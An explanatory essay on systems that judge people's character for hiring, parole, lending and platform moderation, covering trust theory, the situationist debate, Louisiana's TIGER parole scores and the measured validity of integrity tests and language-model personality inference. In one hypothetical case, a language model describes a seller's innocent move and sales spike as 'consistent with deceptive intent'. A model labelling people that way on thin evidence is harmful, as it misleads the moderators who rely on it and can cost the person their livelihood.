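# AI systems that judge people's character in hiring, parole, lending and content moderation

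## What it means for an AI system to judge character

Employers, parole authorities, lenders and online platforms must decide whom to trust, and many now use software for part of that work. A program processes an interview transcript, criminal record, bank history or log of account activity, and produces a number, a category or a few sentences about the person. The institution then decides whether to hire the person, grant parole, make the loan or close the account. These are gatekeeping decisions, meaning decisions that grant or deny a person something important.

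Character tests are older than AI systems. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that paper-and-pencil honesty tests existed in the United States as early as the 1920s, and that by 1990 an estimated 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used them to screen job applicants. Newer systems can use many more kinds of material, and some give their answers in prose. Whether any of these answers is a judgement of character depends on what character is.

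### Character, integrity and reputation

On the definition in *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in a psychology handbook, a person's moral character comprises their dispositions to think, feel and act morally. A disposition is a standing tendency, and a trait is such a tendency with a name: honesty, say, or courage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue, meaning an excellent trait of character, as a disposition well entrenched in the person who has it, unlike a mere habit. So "she returned the wallet" reports one act. "She is honest" covers the next wallet too, and her expense forms, and probably her reasons for giving the first wallet back. A claim of that second sort, that someone has a lasting moral trait, is a character judgement. (Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that people have traits steady enough to support one.)

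Integrity is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity*, people ordinarily think that a person of integrity is consistent with themselves and that integrity has something to do with acting morally. But someone can be consistent without acting morally. The entry gives the example of a used-car seller who is wholeheartedly dedicated to getting as much money as possible for each car and will lie to set up a deal. This person may have no inner conflict, yet hardly anyone would call them a model of integrity.

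Test publishers use "integrity" in a more practical sense than philosophers do. The Office of Technology Assessment defined integrity tests as written tests meant to identify job applicants who are relatively likely to steal at work or behave "counterproductively", which can include lateness and abuse of sick leave. Some definitions of dishonesty at work include taking part in a strike. Under such a definition, an employee who strikes on principle could be judged to lack integrity, even though the strike could show integrity in the philosophers' sense.

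Reputation is also distinct from character. *Reputation and morality* defines it as public opinion of a person's character, so other people determine it. A former manager's reference or a seller's star rating is primarily evidence of reputation. It is evidence of character only to the extent that the people who supplied it judged accurately and reported fairly. American credit-reporting law also lists character and general reputation separately.

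### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. A person can deserve trust without receiving it, and people often trust someone who doesn't deserve it. Trust usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. Someone may sensibly trust an electrician with the wiring but not with the children. Trustworthiness is therefore how far a person deserves to be relied on in a given matter, and a "trustworthiness" score is incomplete if it doesn't specify what the person is being trusted to do.

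Much of the research on the subject follows Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Three perceived characteristics of the other party feed this willingness:

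- Ability: the skills and competence that give someone influence in a specific domain. Later writers often call it competence.
- Benevolence: how far the person seems to want to do good to the one who trusts them, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity: how far the person seems to hold to principles that the one who trusts them finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity are each a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. One possible mentor has outstanding abilities and well-known integrity but no particular attachment to the employee. The employee perhaps shouldn't confess a mistake to this manager, who may use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A manager can have high ability and integrity without being benevolent toward the employee, and benevolence is what matters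 most in this decision.

Benevolence in this sense takes time to show, so Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the person deciding relies mainly on third-party reports and some observation. Most gatekeeping decisions happen at that stage, between strangers, which may partly explain why the institutions that make them care so much about integrity.

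They also insist that trust is more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people who bring bad news is predictable, so nobody risks bringing any. An accurate prediction of what someone will do can inform a decision to trust them, but it is not the same as finding them trustworthy.

### Three things a system may do

A system may score a trait directly, giving the trait's name and a value for it. Integrity tests are the clearest example. Some ask openly "how honest are you?" or whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others hide their purpose and ask how often applicants blush or whether they make their bed. Newer products can work without a questionnaire. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, has described software from Talent Select AI, a Milwaukee company, that measures candidates' personality and motivational traits from the words they use in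 interviews. Polli, Kassir and colleagues (2021) make the sellers' case for moving away from questionnaires in *Cognitive Science as a New People Science for the Future of Work*, a brief that staff of the assessment vendor pymetrics largely wrote. They argue that behavioural data from digital assessments can measure people's cognitive, social and emotional traits without people having to describe themselves.

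A system may instead predict an outcome. A risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a person is to do a defined thing, such as reoffend or default on a loan, within a set time. Readers tend to add a moral judgment that the score doesn't contain, taking "high risk of default" to mean "irresponsible" and "moderate risk of reoffending" to mean "not reformed". These readings are often wrong because outcomes also depend on things other than character. For example, a careful borrower may default because the local factory closed, and a dishonest clerk may steal nothing from the till because he has no access to it.

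A system may also give its verdict in words. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language, and anyone can paste in a cover letter and ask it whether the writer seems honest. Nobody has to define "honest" first, or decide what conduct, over what period, would prove the answer wrong. A verdict on character can also be implicit in the answer to another question. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) gave five models descriptions of people and asked, among other things, how much to lend a business owner and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The paper points out that a loan figure implies some level of trust in the applicant even when nobody has asked for a trust score.

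### Four people

The differences between these systems are easier to see through examples of particular people. Of the four people below, only Calvin Alexander is real.

Denise applies for a job as a cashier and records a video interview. The employer's software transcribes it and scores her honesty and conscientiousness from her choice of words. She gets 58 out of 100, and the employer doesn't call her back because its cutoff is 60.

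In April 2025, ProPublica and Verite News reported on Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana who was nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. A computerised scoring system called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk of reoffending, and under a 2024 law only prisoners rated low risk may go before the parole board.

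Rafiq moved to the country eighteen months ago and wants to borrow $6,000 for a van. He has paid his rent on time every month, but he has never had a loan or a credit card, so his credit file is nearly empty. The lender's model instead uses his bank transactions and phone bills to estimate whether he will repay.

Hollis sells second-hand cameras through an online marketplace. She moves house and sells off her stock in one week. A fraud model flags her account because of the new address and the jump in sales, and the platform freezes the account with $2,300 in it. A language model writes a summary for the moderator that describes the pattern as "consistent with deceptive intent".

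### What institutions want and what people stand to lose

Volume is the most common reason for using such systems. A large platform has more accounts than its staff could ever look at one by one. The Louisiana senator behind the parole law, Patrick McMath, likewise argued that unrealistic petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. (That argument fits Louisiana poorly: by the parole board's own reports, which ProPublica checked, the number of cases it heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023.)

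Employers also have financial reasons to test applicants' character. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an industry estimate that employee theft, vandalism, bribery and other nonviolent crimes cost American businesses $40 billion a year. It also noted that employers feared lawsuits for negligent hiring, and that a machine-marked paper test is cheap to run, assuming it works. A fixed formula also gives the same score to the same answers, whereas two interviewers may disagree about an applicant for reasons that have more to do with the interviewers.

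The person being judged may have a job, a loan or a livelihood at stake. For Alexander, it is the remaining five years of a sentence that his family fears he will not outlive. His daughter had made up a room for him. About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole.

Being labeled dishonest can itself harm an applicant. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that someone with a poor score in mathematics can look for work that needs little mathematics, but there are virtually no jobs for which an employer wants dishonesty. Stable scores can also harm an honest applicant whom the test misjudges, because every employer that uses the test can reject them. Interviewers make different mistakes, so an honest applicant who fails with one may succeed with the next.

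### How a score becomes a decision

Alexander's case shows each step between the data and the decision. The inputs to TIGER include the prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and any earlier revocations of parole, but nothing he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. The model is the formula or trained program that combines the inputs, giving more weight to some than to others. TIGER gives a lot of weight to past parole violations, and Alexander had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. His score was "moderate risk".

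The next step is the threshold, which determines how people with different scores are treated. Louisiana's legislature set it between low and moderate. A human reviewer may then be able to depart from the score. In Louisiana that would have been the parole board, but the new law bars the board from hearing anyone who scores above the threshold, and a hearing was cancelled as a result.

The same score can lead to opposite outcomes under different rules. Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but he came before the board in 2021, when the rating was one consideration among several. The warden praised his work on his addictions. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, had a full-time job as a truck driver and had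 kept to the terms of his parole. His success does not show that the rating was bad, since most prisoners rated "moderate" might do well in any case.

Thresholds also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the person. The Office of Technology Assessment found that employers' cut-off scores for integrity tests varied with the workplace, the client's wishes and the number of applicants at the time, and that between 30% and 60% of test-takers fell below them. In a month with few applicants, the employer might set the cut-off at 55, and Denise would get her call. The purpose of a score can also change. TIGER's developers meant it to direct counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend, so a high rating was supposed to bring a prisoner more help.

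### The measures

A handful of statistical terms recur in the research on all such systems.

Correlation measures how closely two things are related, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Suppose 100 cashiers are split into an upper and a lower half by test score, and again by job performance. If the correlation between the two splits is 0, 25 of the 50 high scorers will be in the better half at work, as expected by chance. If it is 0.2, 30 will be, and if it is 1, all 50 will be. In the studies of integrity tests and counterproductive behaviour that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.62, and all but two were below 0.35.

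A measure is reliable if it gives the same person the same result when repeated. If Denise records a second interview on another day and gets 74 instead of 58, though nothing about her has changed, the score is unreliable, and whether she gets the job could depend on when she was interviewed.

People often confuse two kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a measure captures the intended trait. Criterion validity is whether it predicts the outcome that matters, such as job performance, and researchers usually express it as a correlation. If applicants who make their beds steal less, a question about bed-making would have some criterion validity, but it would still be unclear whether it measured honesty, tidiness or a settled home life.

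A measure can also be reliable without being valid. Someone who once stole but has since become thoroughly honest must keep answering yes to "did you ever steal?". The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a thief who lied on the first test and then reformed might tell the truth on the second and get a lower score for it.

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. ProPublica reported that in Louisiana, 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2% of those released on parole. Boards choose whom to parole, so the gap does not prove that parole itself prevents crime. A prediction about one prisoner starts from the base rate for his group, so which group he belongs to makes a large difference.

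A false positive is a person flagged as a risk who would not have done the predicted thing. A false negative is a person whom the system clears and who then does it. How many of each a system produces depends on the base rate as well as on the quality of the system. Imagine a tool that flags 70% of the people who would do the thing and 30% of the people who would not, and apply it to two groups of 1,000:

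| Base rate | Would do it | Correctly flagged | False negatives | False positives | False positives as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 220 | 154 | 66 | 234 | 60% |
| 5% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 285 | 89% |

The tool is the same in both rows. When the outcome is rare, most of the people it flags are harmless, because there are many more harmless people to flag by mistake. A stricter threshold for flagging would produce fewer false positives but more false negatives.

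Real figures for theft are similar to those in the second row. In the studies the Office of Technology Assessment examined, employers hired everyone who took the test and later caught between 2% and 10% of them stealing. Of those who had failed the test, 73% to 97% were never caught. Test publishers reply, fairly, that theft is hard to detect and that some of these apparent false positives were probably thieves, though nobody knows how many.

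Those studies could count errors only because the employers hired even the people who failed, which seldom happens in ordinary screening. If Louisiana releases a man who then commits a robbery, the mistake is visible, but no record will show whether Alexander would have lived quietly in his daughter's spare room.

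## Whether people have characters stable enough to measure

The software gave Denise 58 out of 100 for honesty based on one recorded interview. Her employer treats the score as a fact about her that will still hold months later, when she is alone with the till. That only makes sense if people have fairly steady characters. Situationists, a school of psychologists and philosophers, argue that most people don't, at least not in the sense that words like "honest" suggest.

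### The situationist argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A character trait implies similar conduct across situations. An honest person is honest in exams, on tax forms and with other people's wallets.
2. Measured conduct varies greatly with the situation, and how someone behaves in one situation is a poor guide to how the same person behaves in a different one.
3. So broad traits explain little of what people do, and most people probably don't have them.

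The first premise is about consistency across different situations, which is easy to confuse with stability in similar ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) uses the example of temperance. Someone who eats moderately at restaurants week after week shows stability. If they also eat moderately at home and at airports, and drink moderately, they show consistency across situations. Situationists readily accept that people show this kind of stability but doubt that they show the consistency.

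The classic evidence for the second premise comes from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in a range of settings. According to *Moral Character*, the correlation between a child's honesty in any two of these settings was only about 0.20. A child's honesty in one setting therefore predicted their honesty in another only slightly better than chance.

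Most people expect behavior to be far more consistent than it is. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) cites a study in which people guessed how often the more honest of two individuals in one situation would also be the more honest in the next. Their typical guess was about 80%. The measured correlation in honesty between situations was 0.23, which implies less than 60%.

Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) extended the problem to personality traits in general. Mischel reviewed decades of research and coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers repeatedly found when they compared a trait score from a questionnaire with anything other than another questionnaire. This matters for character tests because an employer who buys an honesty questionnaire wants to know how applicants will behave. Mischel later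 wrote that researchers had spent years looking for consistency in the wrong places. He also complained that readers had taken him to mean that people show no consistency at all.

Philosophers took up the argument three decades later, mainly against the Aristotelian view that good character is firm and hard to change. Gilbert Harman and John Doris relied on experiments about helping. In one, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. In another, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. 70% of those who were alone did something, but only 7% of those beside a stranger who sat still. They argued that a compassionate person's willingness to help would not depend so much on finding a coin or sitting beside a passive stranger.

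Doris concluded that people typically have only "local" traits, which are tied to narrow circumstances. A person might reliably help pick up dropped papers after finding a dime and reliably fail to help otherwise. He allowed that a few people might be truly virtuous. Harman went further, writing that there may be no such thing as character. Part of his argument was that people tend to explain conduct by character and overlook circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that effects seen in laboratories may not pervade everyday judgements of other people, so Harman's conclusion doesn't follow.

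The helping experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The dime study had replication problems. More importantly, each experiment compared groups and observed each person in only one condition, so it can show that situations matter but not how any individual behaves across several of them. None of the experiments measured honesty. The correlations from Hartshorne and May are a more serious challenge for gatekeeping decisions.

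### Averages and single acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein made the most influential reply in 1979. He showed for several kinds of behaviour that measurements become much more reliable when researchers average them over many occasions. Averaging cancels out much of the effect that circumstances have on single acts. A child might cheat on Monday because the teacher left the room, or own up on Thursday because a friend was watching.

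The arithmetic is short. Suppose that any two acts by the same person correlate at *r*. Then the average of *k* acts correlates with the average of *k* further acts at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. The correlation between the average of *k* acts and one further act is *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)). With *r* at 0.20, roughly Hartshorne and May's figure, the results are:

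| Acts averaged | Correlation with the average of as many further acts | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Epstein therefore accepts the second premise, since single acts do vary as much as the situationists say, but he denies that the conclusion follows. Traits may explain little of what a person does in one afternoon but much of what they do over a year. But as the right-hand column shows, even a person's true average would correlate at only 0.45 with their next act, and Doris points out that Epstein himself called predicting particular acts in particular situations "usually hopeless".

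William Fleeson attacks the first premise, that a trait implies similar conduct in every situation. He treats a trait as a distribution: a person behaves in a wide range of ways, and the trait is where that range is centred. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), describes studies in which people carried electronic organisers for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, on a scale of 1 to 7, for traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The typical person varied more from one occasion to another than people differed from each other on average. Yet each person's average for one week correlated with their average for another at around 0.9. On this account an honest person can tell some lies, just as an extravert can be quiet in a seminar. (Philosophers who think that honesty excludes certain acts altogether will find this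 too lenient.)

Christian Miller accepts much of what the situationists say about virtue, including that most people are neither honest nor dishonest in the traditional sense. But he rejects the assumption, implicit in the first premise, that a broad trait must produce uniformly good or uniformly bad conduct. Miller (2023) argues that most people have "mixed" character, with broad traits made up of both morally good and morally bad dispositions. A 2014 review of Miller's book on the theory describes an experiment in which researchers made people feel guilty, for example about breaking a camera, and those people were more inclined soon afterwards to help someone who had dropped some candy. On Miller's reading, these people have a real and lasting disposition to help, which guilt strengthens, so their conduct varies because of their character.

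Recent evidence also casts some doubt on the second premise. *Moral Character* describes a study by Meindl and colleagues (2015), who tracked college students for nine days. How honest, compassionate or fair students were at one point in a day predicted how they were later that day, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.74. Averages over half the study predicted averages over the other half, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.97. These correlations are much higher than 0.20, but the students rated themselves, and someone who likes to think of herself as honest may report being honest however she behaves. A second study avoided this problem by having coders classify snippets of recorded speech, and still found correlations above 0.47 for behaviours such as gratitude and condescension. That is better evidence of consistency, but it may not extend to behaviours such as theft.

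Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, notes that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between traits and behavior are about as large as the effects in some of the famous experiments on the power of situations, so if traits explain little, many situations do too. With correlations of this size, a prediction between two outcomes is right 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

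Together, the replies refute the claim that people have no characters. But they don't justify the everyday belief that an employer who knows a worker is honest can predict what the worker will do when a customer leaves an envelope of cash on the counter.

### From a few observations to a score

A well-measured trait could predict average behaviour quite well, such as how much a cashier's till will be short over five years. It would be much less useful for predicting a single event, such as whether a finance director will divert one large payment on one bad day. A firm that hires 1,000 cashiers also benefits from averaging over people, which no individual cashier does. The firm's total losses may fall as predicted even if the scores are wrong about many of the people it rejected.

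All of this assumes that the trait is well measured, and a score built on a few observations has much the same weakness as one built on a single act. The thousands of words in Denise's interview all come from one situation, on one day, in front of one camera. If nerves made her hedge, they probably made her hedge throughout, so analysing more words from the same interview would mostly give a better measurement of that interview. Epstein averaged over separate occasions, and to learn whether someone is consistent across situations, those occasions also have to differ in kind.

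Rafiq, the van buyer with the nearly empty credit file, is in a better position. He has paid his rent on time for eighteen months, so the lender has eighteen observations of a regular payment from the same income, which is nearly what it wants to predict. Even a situationist could use this record, because the lender needs only a local trait of paying monthly bills. The inference gets weaker as the circumstances change, for example if the loan payment is three times the rent. It is hard to say in general how much they must change before the old record stops being useful. A related complaint, in a review of Doris's later book, *Lack of Character*, is that he gives no satisfactory account of what counts as a situation.

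Mischel's later work suggests a position between one broad trait and many narrow ones. He and his colleagues watched children at a summer camp and described each child by "if… then" patterns, such as hitting back when a peer teases but staying calm when an adult gives a warning. Two children with the same average aggression could have quite different patterns. Employers would find an applicant's pattern useful, but such patterns are hard to measure. In one analysis that Funder cites, stability was around 0.80 for people's general dispositions but only about 0.30 for their individual patterns.

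### Trust in general and trust in one matter

The same issue arises for trust, since people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The philosopher Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) described trust as letting someone else take care of something one values. The political theorist Russell Hardin held that people trust someone in a given matter when they believe that person has reason to take their interests seriously in that matter, often because the person wants the relationship to continue.

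Graham, a hypothetical borrower, has defaulted on two loans in six years. Over the same period he has counted the takings at a cinema, and no money has gone missing. Anyone who believes in general trustworthiness has to treat half of this record as misleading. Perhaps Graham is unreliable and the cinema has been lucky. Hardin's account can accept both halves, because Graham sees his manager every day and wants to keep his job, but will never deal with the lender again.

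Whether the defaults should worry Graham's next employer depends on why they happened. If the cinema cut his hours both times, they are almost no evidence about his honesty. If he is far too optimistic about money, he may be a bad choice to manage a budget but a good one to guard a safe. If he thinks large companies can afford to lose a few thousand dollars, a large company has some reason to hesitate before hiring him. The loan file usually records the default without the reason. An overall trust score that blends his borrowing and work records would place him somewhere in the middle, overrating him as a borrower and underrating him as a cashier.

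Broad judgements still have some value. Often there is no evidence from a similar situation, as when someone applying for a first job has never worked a till. Funder also warns that traits become less informative as they become narrower. Saying that a woman dominates business meetings because she tends to dominate business meetings explains nothing, while a broad trait at least yields predictions about new circumstances, which may turn out wrong.

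The broadest judgement, of how good a person is overall, is the hardest to defend. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, imagine a "moralometer" that would help people decide whom to hire or lend money to. Building one would require deciding which characteristics are good and how to weigh them against each other, for example kindness against honesty, on a common scale. They also suggest that overall goodness may resemble socioeconomic status, which sums up income, education and occupation without causing any of them. In that case, two people could be equally good overall and share hardly any tendencies. Sun and Schwitzgebel think that measuring honesty alone raises similar but milder problems.

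### People who change

Suppose Martin stole from his employer when he was 22 and is now 40. Calling him dishonest is a claim about the present, and it can stop being true even though the record of the theft stays accurate and unchanged. A character judgement based on the old theft therefore includes a second claim, usually unstated, that the disposition behind it has lasted.

How often such dispositions last is a statistical question, and the studies of stability above provide little evidence on it. Fleeson's participants kept their relative positions from week to week, and the students in the honesty study did so over nine days. People can be very stable over short periods and still change a lot over long ones. Suppose people's average honesty in one year correlated at 0.9 with their average in the next, and each year's level depended only on the year before. After eighteen years the correlation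 would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 0.15. Real traits may well change more slowly than this, but someone has to measure how fast they change before anyone gives weight to a theft from eighteen years ago.

What counts as reform is also unclear. Doris advises people who want to behave well to rely less on their characters and more on avoiding morally dangerous situations. In his example, a married person declines a candlelit dinner with a flirtatious colleague. Martin may have gone straight in the same way, by dropping his old friends and taking jobs that don't involve cash. An Aristotelian would say that his honesty remains unproven, because good conduct without temptation is little evidence of virtue. A landlord need not care about this, but an employer about to give him the keys to the safe has more reason to, because the job would expose him to the kind of temptation he has been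 avoiding.

Even if statistics show that people with one old theft are still slightly more likely to steal than people with none, whether to use that fact against Martin is a moral question. He can't undo the theft, so a score that always counts it in full, like parole rules that rest on unchangeable facts, gives him no way to earn a better one. Calling him dishonest also blames him for a trait he may have worked for years to lose. And if employers won't hire him to work at a till, he can't build up the ten honest years there that would clear him.

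The people a mistake would harm also have a claim to caution. If Martin applies to manage elderly clients' savings, his wish for a fresh start doesn't cancel that claim, and twenty thefts over a decade would call for more caution than one at 22. A gatekeeper can take both claims seriously by asking how closely the old conduct resembles what the new job would tempt him to do, and what he has done since when he had the chance to steal.

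## Validity: what hiring tools measure and predict

An employer hiring a cashier can seldom find out whether applicants stole the last time they had the chance. It can instead give them a test or have software score an interview. The employer then needs to know whether the score measures honesty (construct validity) and whether it predicts what people do at work (criterion validity). Psychologists have decades of evidence on paper tests but much less on the software.

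### Paper integrity tests

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) was the first comprehensive attempt to pool results from many studies of these tests. The researchers requested data from the publishers and developers of the 43 tests then known to be in use in the United States, and collected 665 correlations. They estimated validities of 0.34 for predicting overall job performance and 0.47 for predicting counterproductive behaviour, which included theft, absence and drug abuse. The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), gives 0.41 for predicting supervisors' ratings of performance. A 1998 summary of hiring methods used that figure, and had been cited more than 6,500 times by 2023.

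These results are better evidence of who makes a useful employee than of who is honest. The tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone. Ones and colleagues also suspected that the tests built from personality questions all measured conscientiousness, which means being dependable, careful and responsible. Conscientiousness probably overlaps with honesty, but a person can be careful and still dishonest, as successful embezzlers are.

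The correlation with counterproductive behaviour also varies a lot around the average of 0.47. Ones and colleagues estimate that the true correlation could be as low as 0.05 in some settings and far above the average in others.

### How reliability limits validity

The correlation of 0.41 is a corrected estimate. In the studies that tested people first and measured their job performance later, the average observed correlation was 0.19, which Ones and colleagues corrected to 0.31. Part of the reason for such corrections is that reliability limits validity.

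Any test score contains some random error, and so does any rating of someone's work. Random error isn't related to anything, so it weakens the correlation between the two:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation between a test and performance ratings can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Ones and colleagues put the average reliability of integrity tests at 0.81 and of supervisors' ratings at 0.52. Even if the trait being tested completely determined performance, the test's correlation with the ratings could therefore be no higher than √(0.81 × 0.52), or about 0.65.

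To correct for error in measuring job performance, Ones and colleagues used a reliability of 0.54 and divided the observed correlation of 0.19 by √0.54, which gives 0.26. They then corrected for range restriction, which raised the figure to 0.31. Employers tend not to hire the lowest scorers, so the people in a study differ less from each other than applicants do, and this also lowers the correlation. They didn't correct for error in the test itself, because employers have to use the test as it is.

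Correcting for unreliable ratings is reasonable in principle, since an employer wants good work, not just good ratings. But the correction treats all disagreement between supervisors as error, even though two supervisors may have seen different parts of the job.

Reliability also matters for individual applicants near a cutoff. Denise, the would-be cashier, scored 58 when she needed 60. Suppose her employer's software is as reliable as the average paper test, and that applicants score 55 on average with a standard deviation of 10. Someone who scores 58 would then have about a one-in-three chance of scoring 60 or more on a second try.

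### The dispute over publishers' data

*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include. Across 104 studies, it found much lower corrected correlations: 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour. For job performance, studies by test publishers averaged 0.27, while studies by everyone else averaged 0.12.

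Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) objected in their reply, *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, that the new analysis covered only part of the available data and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) gave the publishers' response in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*. They took the results as confirmation that the tests are meaningfully related to counterproductive behaviour and blamed the more cautious conclusions on the analysis's limited scope.

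Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that they had gone back to the studies behind the 1993 paper. Only about 30% of those they could obtain met their criteria. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high figures, with corrected correlations of up to 0.80 in studies that used the polygraph.

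Even without cheating, publishers may get 0.27 where outsiders get 0.12 because they know their tests better, run them in more suitable jobs, or are less inclined to write up a failure. Ones and colleagues had found almost no difference between published and unpublished results in their own data. That is some reassurance, but it isn't conclusive, because a publisher's staff can write both kinds. An employer comparing tests should probably expect a figure closer to the outsiders' until it sees good evidence for a higher one.

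Another gap in the 2012 data matters more for claims about honesty. Integrity tests correlated at 0.42 with counterproductive behaviour that employees admitted to, but at only 0.15 with employers' records and 0.11 with reports by other people. There are two plausible explanations:

- Records miss most misconduct. Suppose a fifth of employees steal and employers catch one thief in ten, at random. A test that correlated at 0.42 with actual stealing would then correlate at only about 0.12 with the records.
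- The same person fills in the test and the later survey. Someone who admits to small thefts on one may admit to them on the other, while an accomplished liar denies everything twice. In that case, 0.42 is partly a measure of candour, which the test penalises.

Both are probably true to some extent, and these averages can't show how much each contributes.

A later reanalysis produced an estimate between those of the two camps. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains a mistake in how the whole field corrected for range restriction, which the same researchers had identified the year before. About 80% of validity studies test people who already have the job. Employers almost never hired those people on the basis of the test being studied, so their scores usually need little correction. Researchers had nonetheless applied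 the large correction that suits studies of applicants. Fixing this mistake lowers the estimated correlation between integrity tests and job performance from 0.41 to 0.31. The correlation still varies a lot between settings, and would be below 0.05 in about a tenth of them.

### What a correlation means for two applicants

Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. How often will that person turn out to be the better worker? If scores and performance both follow normal distributions, the differences between the two applicants in score and in performance also correlate at *r*. The chance that both differences point the same way is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. For a correlation of 0.30, this comes to about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (The figure of 65% that Funder's method gives for the same correlation answers a slightly different question,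 about people sorted into two equal classes.)

| Estimate for job performance | Correlation | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity tests, non-publishers' studies (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | 0.12 | 54% |
| Integrity tests, all studies (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | 0.15 | 55% |
| Integrity tests (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Integrity tests (*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*) | 0.41 | 63% |
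| Structured interviews (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.42 | 64% |

These percentages are all low, and structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, were the best method that Sackett and colleagues examined. But a large employer can gain a lot from a weak predictor. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.31 with job performance and the employer hires only the top-scoring tenth of a big pool, its average recruit will be better at the job than about 70% of applicants.

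The people a test turns away have more reason to complain, especially when the test is meant to detect misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour. If 5% of applicants would commit serious misconduct and the lowest-scoring 30% fail, that correlation implies that about 9% of those who fail would commit it, compared with about 3% of those who pass, again assuming normal distributions. An employer could reasonably want that threefold difference, but about 91% of the applicants it rejected would not have committed serious misconduct.

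### Inferring personality from interviews and text

Newer software infers traits from what applicants say or write. Researchers usually check its scores against those from a questionnaire, most often one that measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

One of the better results comes from a model that Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke developed in 2022. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model drew on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts and predicted scores on HEXACO, a set of six traits, with an average correlation of 0.37. HEXACO is especially relevant here because it includes honesty-humility. However, applicants have a reason to present the same flattering picture in interviews and on questionnaires, so some of the correlation could reflect how they present themselves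 to employers.

General-purpose language models have done worse on ordinary speech. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models estimate the traits of American adults from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the estimates with a ten-item questionnaire from the same session, which 518 people had completed properly. The highest correlation was 0.25 for a trait (conscientiousness) and 0.27 for a single questionnaire item ("tends to be lazy").

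For one of the models, correlations rose with longer transcripts, peaked at about 1,000 words, and were lower with the full interview.

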